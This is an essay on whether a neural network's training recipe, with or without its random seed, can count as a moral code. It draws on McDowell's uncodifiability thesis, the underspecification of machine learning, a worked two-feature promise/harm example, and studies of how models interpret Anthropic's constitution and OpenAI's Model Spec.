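# Whether a Training Recipe with Random Seeds Counts as a Moral Code

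## Moral codes, training recipes and random seeds

A moral code is a finite body of rules or instructions meant to settle what is right or permitted, and codification is the making of one. Most codes consist of sentences that somebody wrote, such as the Ten Commandments or a medical association's code of ethics. In recent years researchers have also built systems that give moral verdicts although nobody wrote down the rules. They collect cases that people have already judged and adjust a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, until its verdicts match those people's judgments. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the makers of Delphi, a prominent example, trained it on 1.75 million human moral judgments, most of them from educated crowd workers in the United States. Critics objected to the narrow sample, especially because the makers presented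 Delphi as a possible source of moral judgment and not just as a description of what the people in the sample thought.

Suppose a team trains such a network twice, with the same examples, network design and training procedure but a different random seed. The seed is a number that starts a pseudorandom generator and so fixes the random choices made during training. Both networks reproduce the human verdict on every case the team has, including cases it held back for testing. But given a new case, a broken promise that hurt nobody, one network returns "wrong" and the other returns "permitted". The question is then which network follows the code.

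The examples cannot determine the answer, since both networks fit them. It is also unclear whether there is a code to follow, and moral philosophers had reasons to doubt it decades before anyone trained a network on moral judgments.

### The uncodifiability thesis

The uncodifiability thesis is the claim that no finite set of rules, applied mechanically, captures what a morally competent person knows. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, gave the thesis its best-known modern statement. He starts from Socrates' thesis that virtue is knowledge and develops it with ideas he finds in Aristotle. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and that noticing is her reason for acting. One might expect what she knows to take the form of a practical syllogism, with a general premise ("one should comfort friends in trouble"), a particular premise ("this friend is in trouble")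 and a conclusion about what to do. If all her good judgments worked this way, a written list of the general premises would be her moral code.

McDowell thinks no such list exists. However carefully someone drafts it, cases will turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". This can happen even if the drafter has not changed her mind, because her view never fit into a formula.

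McDowell's discussion of kindness shows why patching the rules may not help. One rule might be to spare people's feelings, but sometimes an action will upset one person while another has a right to it, and the right is what matters. So a kind person must also be sensitive to rights and able to tell when a right should prevail over a hurt feeling. McDowell sees no limit on how such considerations can combine in one situation, and he concludes that nobody can rank them in advance. When a friend's trouble gives someone a reason to miss a pleasant party, she sees the trouble as the fact that matters in that situation, without relying on a general ranking of friendship over parties.

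McDowell calls it a prejudice to assume, as many readers will, that her judgments can be consistent with one another only if there is a formula behind them. He argues against this assumption using Wittgenstein's remarks on continuing a rule, and he also considers how people learn. A teacher tells or shows a pupil what to do in a few instances, with some explanation of why, and the pupil then goes on to new instances unaided. McDowell prefers to say that the teaching changes which situations the pupil sees as similar, and that it can do so because teacher and pupil share a human nature and a way of life. For the pupil to work out a universal formula from those few instances would take what he calls a leap of divination. A classifier also has to go on to new cases from a limited stock of examples, but it doesn't share a human nature with the people who train it.

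McDowell does not prove the thesis. He says that codification should look implausible to an unprejudiced eye, then tries to remove the prejudice. He also does not hold that moral principles are useless or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) places him among those who think practical wisdom cannot be fully reduced to principles, which is a milder position than the claim that there are none. Philosophers who defend principles have a good reply to the perceptual part of his account. A fluent speaker can just "see" that a sentence is ungrammatical even if rules govern grammar, so seeing what to do is no evidence that rules are absent. They also point out that a consideration can count for an action in one setting and against it in another while following a pattern that somebody could write down. *Virtues and rules*, an essay on the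 same dispute, criticizes this style of attack, describing complaints about "mechanical" procedures in ethics as one of the best-known rhetorical tropes in contemporary philosophy.

### From people to machines

McDowell was writing about people. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) used the thesis to argue against autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without direct human control. One of their two objections is that a machine can exercise moral judgment only if such judgment is codifiable, and since it is not, no machine can exercise it.

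They mainly argue that moral judgment cannot be codified, and they find support among philosophers outside McDowell's tradition. Mill, a utilitarian, wrote that no one can frame rules of conduct so as to require no exceptions, and Kantians allow that it takes judgment to work out which principle one is acting on. They leave open what moral judgment requires instead of a code, which might be consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust principles and intuitions to each other. But they hold that no programmed machine, present or future, can have it. They concede that a machine might make fewer factual mistakes than a soldier and time its actions better, but their objection is to mistakes of moral judgment. Groff and Symons (2023) later asked a related question in Aristotle's terms, which was whether a machine could, in principle, make the judgment calls of a practically wise person.

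Purves and colleagues say much less in defence of the premise that machine judgment needs a code. They rely on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a computer must work from a discrete list of instructions and that no such list could reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions. The philosopher John Danaher disputed this premise. He agreed that programs consist of step-by-step instructions but argued that these need not be moral principles. In machine learning, the programmer supplies rules of statistical induction and the machine derives its own way of sorting cases from a large set of samples, so nobody has to articulate what makes an act wrong. Danaher added that copying a human brain onto silicon would also avoid the need for a list of principles. He admitted that machine learning has problems, and he was generally wary of claims about what artificial intelligence can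 never do, because such claims tend to fail.

The reply succeeds if "codifiable" means that a person could write the principles down. But Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could adopt a weaker reading, on which any finite set of instructions that a computer can apply without discretion counts as a code. A trained network is a finite list of numbers applied in this way, so on this reading machine judgment does need a code, and the machine gets it through training. The uncodifiability thesis would then imply that every trained network goes wrong somewhere, however good its examples. Conversely, a defender of codes could argue that if some network did match a morally competent person on every case, the finite set of instructions would exist and training would have found it.

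Both lines of thought are based on the assumption that training is a kind of codification. What happens in training determines whether this is true and which part of the process would be the code.

### What goes into training and what comes out

A training recipe is the dataset, architecture, objective and procedure that produce a network, with the random choices left unspecified. For a moral classifier, the dataset is a set of described cases, each with a verdict. The architecture is the network's layout, including the number of layers, their widths and how the parts connect. The objective is a formula that measures how far the network's outputs are from the verdicts in the dataset. The procedure covers the rest, such as how many examples the network processes at a time, how large each adjustment is and when training stops.

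To start training, the computer sets the network's initial weights to random numbers. It then shuffles the dataset, takes a small batch of cases, and computes the network's outputs for them. It scores these outputs with the objective, works out which direction of change in each weight would improve the score, and moves every weight a little in that direction. It then repeats the process with the next batch. Many recipes also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step so that the network does not depend on any one of them.

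A pseudorandom generator determines the initial weights, the order of the data and the dropout pattern. The seed is the number that starts the generator, and the same seed produces the same sequence of numbers again. A training run may use more than one generator, so "the same recipe with a different seed" can mean slightly different things in different laboratories. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) distinguishes a train seed, which sets the initial weights, from a data seed, which sets the order of the examples, and nothing else in those training runs was random. In the runs behind *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed controlled the initial weights and dropout, but a separate generator shuffled the data, so three runs with different seeds went through the examples in the same order.

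The distinction between recipe and seed can be unclear. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models of five sizes under nine new seeds each, with the same data, code and settings throughout. Their software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences of fixed length, so each new seed changed where the same documents were cut and joined, producing sequences that no other run contained.

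Training produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine how a network turns inputs into outputs. The mapping that the weights compute is the learned function. Two networks with different weights can compute the same function and so agree on every possible case. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but none of the outputs. For a moral code, the disagreements that matter are between learned functions.

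Whether the seed affects the learned function is an empirical question. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) asks which parts of a network's final performance come from its starting point and which parts training erases. Researchers have often assumed that training erases nearly everything. In the project behind *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), scores changed when the team varied only the seed. Until then, the team had been ranking recipes by their scores on the unstated assumption that a recipe would score the same on every run.

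### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, named the condition that lets seeds matter. A recipe is underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere. Let *f* be a learned function, *X* a case, *Y* its correct label and ℓ a measure of error. The risk of *f* is its average error on cases from the training source, R(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)], which the standard test estimates on examples not used in training. When a recipe is underspecified, many different functions have nearly the same low risk. The test cannot distinguish between them, so the recipe returns one more or less arbitrarily.

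Their simplest illustration comes from epidemiology. In a standard epidemic model, β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and *D* is the number of days they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of roughly β − 1/*D*, and only that difference can be estimated from early data. A transmission rate of 0.3 with five infectious days and a rate of 0.2 with ten both give a growth rate of 0.1, so both fit the early case counts. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent, the same kind of stepwise adjustment used to train neural networks, and found that the starting value of *D* determined which pair of values they got. Two of their fits matched the observed data identically but predicted peaks of infection that differed by orders of magnitude.

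They distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure, in which the data mislead. If the crowd workers behind a moral dataset shared a prejudice, a network trained on their verdicts would have to absorb it to score well, so one would expect to find the prejudice under every seed. With underspecification, the data may be perfectly sound but too limited to settle how the network judges other cases.

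### Two features, four functions

A small moral example shows how a dataset can leave some kinds of case uncovered. Suppose each case has two yes/no features, whether someone broke a promise and whether someone came to harm. That allows four kinds of case, but the dataset contains only two. People judged the cases with both features wrong and the cases with neither permitted. The dataset has no cases of a broken promise without harm or of harm without a broken promise.

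A function that assigns "wrong" or "permitted" to four kinds of case can do so in sixteen ways. The two labels rule out twelve of them. These four remain:

| Promise broken | Someone harmed | Label in the data | Promise function | Harm function | Both function | Either function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| no | no | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted | permitted |
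| yes | no | none | wrong | permitted | permitted | wrong |
| no | yes | none | permitted | wrong | permitted | wrong |

More data from the same source would not help, because it would only repeat the top two rows. Larger examples have the same problem, because each kind of case without a label doubles the number of functions that fit the data. With ten yes/no features there are 1,024 kinds of case, and a dataset that covered 1,000 of them would still leave 2²⁴ functions that fit, nearly 17 million.

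The simplest possible network to train on this data has two weights, *a* for the promise feature *P* and *b* for the harm feature *H*, where each feature is +1 for yes and −1 for no. The network computes the score *aP* + *bH* and returns "wrong" if the score is above zero and "permitted" if it is below. Because *P* and *H* are equal in every training example, each step of training adds the same amount to *a* as to *b*. Training therefore increases *a* + *b*, which lets the network classify the labelled cases correctly, but it never changes *a* − *b*, which is the score for a harmless broken promise.

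Say one seed starts the weights at *a* = 0.3 and *b* = −0.1, and training adds 2 to each. The network ends with 2.3 and 1.9. It scores 4.2 on the cases with both features and −4.2 on the cases with neither, so it gets all the data right. A harmless broken promise scores 0.4 and comes out wrong, while harm without a broken promise scores −0.4 and comes out permitted. This network has learned the promise function. Another seed starts the weights at −0.2 and 0.5. After the same training they stand at 1.8 and 2.5. The network is just as accurate on the data, but now the harmless broken promise scores −0.7 and is permitted, and harm without a broken promise is wrong. It has learned the harm function. The seed fixed the verdicts on both missing cases before the network had processed a single example. (The "both" and "either" functions need one more weight, a constant added to every score. Training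 pushes the constant toward zero but may stop before it gets there, and what is left over can tip both missing cases the same way.)

Real networks are much larger, and the order of their training data matters as well as their initial weights. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built a counterpart of the two-feature example with strings of parentheses. They trained 270 small Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to sort strings into true and false. Under a counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. A nesting rule also requires each closing parenthesis to match an earlier opening one. The training data contained only strings on which the two rules agree, and all the networks learned to sort such strings almost perfectly. The researchers then tested them on strings like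 "())(", which satisfy the counting rule but not the nesting rule. Some networks had learned the counting rule, others came close to the nesting rule, and for some recipes changing only the seed moved a network most of the way from one to the other.

Eighteen of the networks followed a rule that fitted neither description: they went by the first symbol alone on unfamiliar strings, although not on familiar ones. The designer of a dataset may therefore be unable to list all the functions that fit it. The recipe also affected which rule the networks learned. Li and colleagues found that every one-layer network trained with weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights a little at each step, ended up counting, whatever its seed, although nothing in the data favoured counting. So when networks with different seeds agree on a new case, the reason may be their architecture or training procedure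 rather than the examples, and they would then agree under any seed.

### Five candidates and four demands

In the two-weight network, one seed leads to the promise function and another leads to the harm function. There are five possible answers to the question of what the moral code is here.

- The recipe is the code. Both networks came from it, and they differ only in choices that it left open.
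- The recipe and its seed together are the code. With the seed in place, nothing about the starting weights or the order of the data remains open.
- The trained model is the code, in which case the two networks embody two codes.
- The code is stochastic, which means that it assigns probabilities to verdicts. If half of all seeds lead to "wrong" for a harmless broken promise, the code attaches a probability of one half to "wrong" in that case.
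- None of these is a code, because a code has to be something that no recipe, model or distribution can be.

Choosing among them requires a view of what a code is for, and one might demand at least four things of a code. One is that it settle cases. A complete code gives a verdict on every case in its domain, but many respectable written codes are incomplete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* distinguishes absolute principles, on which every broken promise is wrong, from contributory principles, on which a broken promise counts against an action but other features may count for it. A list of contributory principles leaves the final weighing to whoever has to decide.

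A code might also have to be readable, so that a person can find out what it requires before acting. A person could do this with a minute's arithmetic if the code consisted of two weights, 2.3 and 1.9, but it would be far harder with several billion.

Moral principles also often serve as standards, which explain why an act is wrong as well as classifying it. A broken promise that hurts someone is wrong according to both the promise function and the harm function, but principles based on the two functions would give different explanations of why it is wrong. The labels in the data don't show which explanation is right.

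Finally, a code might have to treat like cases alike. This requirement is weaker than it seems, because someone who lies to strangers but never to friends can be consistent if their principle is "don't lie to your friends". Each of the two networks is consistent too, since it always gives the same verdict on a harmless broken promise. But if two people each break a promise without harming anyone, and their cases go to different networks, they will get opposite verdicts.

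## The view that the recipe is the code

The main reason to call the recipe the code is that people write, debate and revise the recipe, and training produces the weights from it. When people disagree about how a moral classifier should behave, they argue about its recipe rather than the values of individual weights. Someone proposes adding cases about medical confidentiality, or complains that all the judges came from one country, and the team edits the dataset and trains again.

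Suppose a finished network permits torturing a prisoner for fun. Its makers will say that the training failed, not that their moral code permits torture. They are treating the network as something that can follow a code well or badly, so the code must be something other than the network. Recipes also outlast networks, since a team may retrain every few months and throw the old weights away while the dataset and the principles behind it stay much the same.

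### Source code and compilers

The best-known version of this idea comes from programming. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into a binary, the string of ones and zeros that a processor runs. In *Software 2.0*, Karpathy (2017) proposed that in machine learning the source code is the dataset and the architecture. The dataset defines the behaviour the developers want, the architecture gives a rough skeleton of the program, and training compiles the two into a binary, the finished network. Karpathy added that architectures and training systems were becoming standard, so most programming of this kind consisted of collecting and cleaning labelled data (quoted in Willison, 2022).

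If a training recipe is comparable to source code, then the recipe is the moral code. Someone who wants to know what a tax program does with a widow's pension reads the source code, because the binary only carries out what is written there. Someone who wants to know what a classifier's moral code requires should likewise look at the dataset and the architecture.

Software developers have had a practical version of this argument. Open-source software comes with its source code so that anyone can study and change it, but it was unclear what the developer of an open model would have to release. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published *The Open Source AI Definition*. Under it, developers who want to call a model open source must release, along with its parameters, the training code and enough information about the data for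 a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system" (InfoQ, 2024).

Critics objected that a developer could satisfy this definition and still withhold the data. If the dataset is the source code, that is like describing a program in detail without publishing it. An essay from All Things Open, a site for open-source developers, defends the compromise. The essayist had also wanted all the raw data released at first, but came to think that datasets are not comparable to source code, because source code gives explicit instructions, whereas training data influences a model through patterns. The Open Source Initiative adds that developers cannot freely distribute all of their raw data, for legal and ethical reasons.

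Neither camp thought weights alone were enough, which favours the recipe. But the definition also requires the weights, and developers often change a model by training its existing weights further, without going back to the original data. The phrase "substantially equivalent" allows for some difference between the original system and the rebuilt one. That difference may be trivial in a photo classifier, but if a rebuilt moral classifier labels the harmless broken promise acceptable when the original labelled it wrong, somebody has to decide whether the two are equivalent.

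### Written values inside the recipe

Delphi's recipe contained cases labeled with moral judgments. Recipes for current language models can also contain a company's written description of the values it wants the model to have, which makes them look much more like a traditional moral code.

Constitutional AI, a technique Anthropic introduced in 2022, is one way prose can enter training. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. A model answers a range of prompts, many of them harmful requests. A copy of the model criticizes each answer against one principle from a written list, called the constitution, and the original model revises its answer. After several rounds, the developers train a new model on the revisions. The new model then writes pairs of answers, a judge model picks the one in each pair that better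 fits a principle, and reinforcement learning pushes the new model toward the kind of answer the judge prefers.

At each of these steps the computer draws the principle at random, so this is one of the choices that a recipe leaves to the seed. The same answer about a broken promise may be checked against a principle about honesty under one seed and a principle about avoiding harm under another.

Anthropic's methods have changed since then. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude, the company's language model, now uses the constitution to produce many kinds of training data. Claude writes material that helps it learn the document, conversations to which the document is relevant, and answers in line with its values. It also ranks possible answers. All of this can be used to train later versions of Claude. This complicates the claim that people write the recipe. People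 wrote the constitution, but a trained model wrote some of the data, so an earlier binary produced part of the source code. Knowing everything the recipe contains would require knowing how that earlier model understood the constitution.

The preface to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) calls the document the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude, and Anthropic aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the document moves away from rigid rules toward reasoning from principles, though it contains some hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons.

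OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says a core reason for having it is that more people should be able to understand AI and help shape it. The *Model Spec* (2025) opens with an overview mainly for human readers, and the rest is direct instructions to the model. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

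OpenAI has given fewer details about how the revised text enters training. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company trains its models to respect the boundaries it sets and is exploring new methods for teaching the values, with results to follow. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that root-level instructions, which rank highest in OpenAI's order of precedence, come only from the Spec. Other parts of the Spec rank lower, and users can override them.

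OpenAI also concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. In its own tests, compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. A company can report such a rate only if it judges the model by a standard outside the model, as one would expect on the recipe view.

However, the standard in these cases is the document, and a recipe also includes details such as batch size, which have no bearing on whether lying is wrong. If Anthropic found that some training data contradicted the constitution, its stated aim of consistency would require it to fix the data. The two companies' practice therefore supports the narrower view that the document is the code and the rest of the recipe is a means of getting a network to follow it. This view can't be applied to a system like Delphi, which has only judged examples and no such document.

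### What a correct compiler preserves

The main objection to the recipe view starts from Karpathy's comparison. Two correct compilers can translate the same source code into different binaries, one faster than the other, but the binaries behave the same way, just as two networks with different weights can compute the same function. If a compiler turned one tax program into two binaries that charged the widow different amounts, its makers would treat the difference as a bug.

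Training is different because two runs can follow the same recipe exactly and produce different results. The two-weight network classified a harmless broken promise as wrong under one seed and permissible under another, and neither run had a bug. If source code determines what a program does, then the recipe is not source code, because it doesn't determine what the network does.

Karpathy's essay also describes training in a way that fits the facts better. The architecture defines a subset of all possible programs, and training searches that subset for "a program that works". The search can stop at any program that works. On this description, the dataset resembles a specification, which states what a program must do and leaves the rest to whoever builds it.

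Specifications often leave some behaviour open. Suppose a hospital orders a program that lists patients by surname, and two patients are called Meier. One program might list the older Meier first, and another the one who arrived first. Both meet the specification, so if the hospital cares about the difference, it has to amend the specification. Programming languages also leave some behaviour open. The C standard, for example, does not fix the order in which a program evaluates the two terms of a sum. If evaluating each term also prints a word, correct compilers can produce binaries that print the words in different orders. A correct compiler therefore preserves the behaviour that the source code specifies, but the binary may also do things that the source code leaves open.

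Someone who thinks the recipe is the code can say the same about training. The recipe codifies the verdicts that every acceptable run shares, and it leaves the others open. To put this more exactly, let *A* be the set of seeds whose runs are acceptable, and let *f*ₛ be the function that training produces with seed *s*. Then:

- The code's verdict on a case *x* is "wrong" if *f*ₛ(*x*) is "wrong" for every *s* in *A*.
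- Its verdict is "permitted" if *f*ₛ(*x*) is "permitted" for every *s* in *A*.
- Otherwise the code has no verdict on *x*.

Two networks that disagree about a harmless broken promise can then both follow the code, because each adds its own verdict where the code has none. Some philosophers treat vague words in a similar way, holding that a man is definitely bald if he counts as bald on every acceptable way of drawing the line. The drawback is that the code has gaps, though many written codes do too.

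### Shared verdicts in the two-feature example

The four functions that fit the dataset about promises and harm agree only on the two kinds of case that have labels. If training could reach all four, the code would contain only those labels. It would still apply to new cases, but only those of the two kinds that people had already judged.

A recipe also includes an architecture, though, and the two-weight network cannot represent all four functions. It gives a harmless broken promise the score *a* − *b* and harm without a broken promise the score *b* − *a*. Unless the weights are equal, one score is positive and the other negative. So every run condemns exactly one of the two missing kinds of case, although the runs disagree about which one.

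The runs share no verdict on either kind of case taken alone, so the definition above leaves both open. Yet every run classifies exactly one of the two as wrong and the other as permitted. It is unclear whether this agreement belongs to the code. If it does, the code includes the strange moral claim that exactly one of these acts is wrong and nothing settles which. That claim would also be there by accident, since a designer could leave out a third weight, the constant, to keep the arithmetic simple, without making a moral decision. Adding the constant makes the "both" and "either" functions reachable, and the agreement disappears.

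The networks that Li and colleagues trained on strings of parentheses raise the same problem. Every one-layer network trained with weight decay ended up counting, so on this view the counting rule is part of those recipes' code. One can accept that result because people chose to use weight decay, though they didn't choose it out of a preference for counting. But the case for the recipe began with the fact that people debate and revise it, and some of the verdicts that all runs share come from settings that nobody debated with those verdicts in mind.

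### Who decides which runs are acceptable

Under this definition, the code depends on the choice of *A*. Removing runs from *A* can only add verdicts to the code, because fewer networks can disagree. If *A* contains one run, the code has a verdict on every case and is the same as that network's learned function. If *A* contains every possible seed, the code may have very few verdicts. Whoever decides which runs are acceptable therefore strongly influences what is right according to the code.

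A good score on held-out cases can't single out one network from an underspecified recipe, because all the networks pass that test. The team could add a test that discards every network that permits a harmless broken promise, so that the remaining ones all condemn it. But then the team has settled the matter itself, just as if it had added a labelled example to the dataset. This is ordinary codification if the test was in the recipe from the start. If the team made up the test after looking at the networks, the code depends on a preference that isn't in the recipe.

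Rare outliers are a further difficulty, because a verdict drops out of the code if even one run differs. Suppose each network departs from the usual verdict on one case in a thousand, at random and independently of the others. Any two networks will agree on about 99.8% of cases, but a thousand will all agree on only about 37% (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and ten thousand on fewer than one in 20,000. Seeds are often 32-bit numbers, which allows more than four billion runs. If "every acceptable run" means all of those, the code contains almost no verdicts.

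Real networks probably do better than this, because their errors are correlated and tend to fall on the same hard cases. The verdict that torturing a prisoner for fun is wrong might stay the same however many times the recipe is run. But some networks are strange, like the eighteen in Li and colleagues' experiment that judged unfamiliar strings by the first symbol alone. If a recipe produced even one network like that, its code would lose every string on which that network disagreed with the rest.

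One could relax the requirement and count a verdict as part of the code if 99% of acceptable runs share it. Rare outliers would then not exclude a verdict, but the collected verdicts might contradict each other. Suppose there are a hundred hard cases and a hundred runs, and each run permits exactly one case, a different one for each run. Each case is judged wrong in 99 runs, so the code forbids all hundred. Yet all the runs agree that at least one case is permissible, though they disagree about which. A percentage of runs is also not very meaningful without a decision about how likely each seed is, and that introduces probabilities, which the recipe view was meant to avoid.

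### How readers disagree about written rules

One could choose *A* by counting a run as acceptable if the resulting network complies with a written statement of values, such as the constitution or the Spec. This works only if careful readers agree about what complies, and researchers have found that they often don't, at least when the readers are language models.

He and colleagues begin with an example in which they told GPT-4 that it was operating an elevator under Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple who seemed not to know this wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the elevator for their own safety. When the researchers told it that time had passed, it let the couple out, on the ground that keeping them there now risked more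 harm than good. Both actions are defensible ways of obeying the same laws.

They then asked five language models whether the responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each of 56 rules from an earlier Anthropic constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85%. One dissenter in five is a low threshold for disagreement, and the models may have disagreed about whether a rule like this applied to an everyday request at all. But the same uncertainty arises in a training pipeline that draws principles at random, and He and colleagues point out that Constitutional AI has no step for checking whether a rule applies.

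Rewording a rule can greatly reduce disagreement over how to apply it. He and colleagues had one model judge conversations under twelve different instructions for interpreting a rule, most of them adapted from the principles courts use to interpret statutes. They measured disagreement by entropy, −Σ *P*(*y*) log *P*(*y*), where *P*(*y*) is the share of the twelve instructions that led to verdict *y*. Entropy is zero when all twelve verdicts match. For the rule "minimize overall threats to humanity", the average was 0.413, about what it would be if one of the twelve verdicts differed from the rest in every conversation. After another model reworded the rule to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", the average fell to 0.033.

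Some of this agreement may come from weaker requirements. One rule originally required the model to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery. The new version required it only not to "promote or condone" them, which reduced the entropy from 0.265 to 0.027. A reply that never mentions torture clearly satisfies the new rule, but readers could disagree about whether it satisfies the old one. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. He et al. caution that a more consistent rule may still not be what the rulemaker intended.

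In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's Spec a harder test. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as doing what a user asks and giving sound business advice. They collected answers from twelve models, five of them OpenAI's, and had three of the twelve judge whether the OpenAI models' answers complied with the Spec.

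One of these judges, OpenAI's o3, had also written some of the answers. The other judges came from Anthropic and Google. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model supplied a detailed one. Two judges applied the Spec's requirement of factual accuracy to it. One passed it because nothing in it was false, and the other failed it because leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate.

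Other cases resemble the hospital's patient list, in that the Spec left behaviour open and several different answers conformed to it. When a user asked how to build self-defence tools, all five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some also suggested safer forms of protection and others just refused, and the judges passed them all.

Zhang and colleagues also found requests for which no answer seemed to conform. The Spec required models to assume that users have good intentions and to avoid giving dangerous help. With some research questions, models broke one instruction by answering and the other by refusing. This is worse for the recipe view than a gap, because if no network can comply, *A* is empty, and by the definition above all acceptable runs trivially share every verdict, including both "wrong" and "permitted". Such conflicts seem to be uncommon. All five models failed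 on 9.7% of the requests where their answers differed most and on 0.7% of those where they differed least, even though Zhang and colleagues had designed the requests to be difficult.

The five models differed in much more than their seeds, so these results show how much the text leaves open, not how much a complete recipe does. A complete recipe also specifies which model judges the answers during training, and the new network learns from that judge's reading of the rules. He et al. suggest that starting from a different base model could significantly change the result under the same rules. The full recipe may be more definite than its text, but only because it includes a particular judge's way of reading the rules, which nobody wrote down or debated.

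Worked examples could narrow the range of readings if they covered difficult cases. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the October 2026 Spec is that many of its new examples don't cover such cases, because several considerations already support the same answer. The promise dataset has the same problem, because every condemned act in it both broke a promise and hurt someone.

OpenAI does not expect the Spec to settle every case. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company warns that a model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases their authors did not fully anticipate. It also warns against a model that privately decides what people "really" want, and it applies both warnings to the Spec's own instructions. In unanticipated cases OpenAI relies on the trained network's judgment, and networks from different seeds may judge differently. For the recipe to settle those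 cases too, it must include something that singles out one network, and the seed is the obvious candidate.

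## The view that the recipe and its seed together are the code

The recipe view gives no verdict on a case when different seeds produce networks that judge it differently. The simplest way to fix this is to make the seed part of the code. A team that publishes its recipe can add the line "seed = 42". The recipe then produces only one network, so the case of the harmless broken promise has a verdict, and nobody has to decide which of several billion runs are acceptable.

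This is possible because an ordinary training run gets its random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program that stretches a short seed into a long sequence of random-looking numbers. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the standard definition from cryptography, which requires that no reasonably fast test can do more than negligibly better than chance at telling the sequence from a truly random one. JAX, a widely used machine-learning library, generates its numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

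The random choices in training follow from the seed by arithmetic, and so do the finished weights. The company Gensyn trained a small language model, Open-1B, on this principle. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that every random choice in the training run derives from a single seed, 42, including which source supplies the next document.

On this view, a moral code is still a finite set of instructions that people can write down, publish and carry out without discretion. It is also complete, provided the network doesn't draw fresh random numbers when it answers. People can still argue about the dataset and the written values, since the seed only fills in what those leave open.

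### How many models a seed can select

It is possible to say exactly how much the seed adds to the recipe. Let *R* be the recipe, *s* the seed and *w* the finished weights. The Kolmogorov complexity of *w* given *R*, written K(*w* | *R*), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs *w* when it receives *R* as input. One such program is "run the recipe with seed *s*". Its length is the length of the seed plus a constant *c*, the number of bits it takes to write the instruction itself. The shortest program can't be longer than this one, so

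K(*w* | *R*) ≤ |*s*| + *c*.

With a 32-bit seed, the recipe can produce at most 2³² models, about 4.3 billion, and fewer if some seeds lead to the same weights. The limit depends on the software. An older version of NumPy, a standard library for numerical work, required seeds that fit in 32 bits. NumPy's documentation page *Random sampling* now suggests 128-bit seeds, which allow up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸ models.

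Open-1B has 1.61 billion weights of 16 bits each, or nearly 26 billion bits. Someone who already has the recipe needs only the seed and a short instruction to recover all of them. But the recipe includes a dataset of about 450 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Written in the simplest way, each token takes 17 bits, so the dataset takes roughly 300 times as many bits as the weights. The seed therefore adds little information to the recipe, but the two together are not compact.

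The bound also limits which functions training can reach. If a dataset leaves 33 kinds of case without a label, 2³³ functions fit it. That is twice the number of 32-bit seeds, so at least half of those functions are unreachable, even if the architecture could represent them all.

### Why one bit can be enough

A 32-bit seed can matter even in a model with billions of weights, because it only has to select the training run that produces the weights, not describe them. A verdict of "wrong" or "permitted" is only one bit, so even the smallest change in a training run could be enough to flip it.

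In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) tested a change of about that size. They trained a 14-layer image classifier 100 times with all the usual random choices held fixed. In each run they changed one initial weight to the next number the computer could represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. Pairs of the trained networks disagreed on 10.6% of the test images, compared with 10.7% when every source of randomness varied. The networks were all about 90% accurate, so comparing their accuracy would reveal little of this disagreement.

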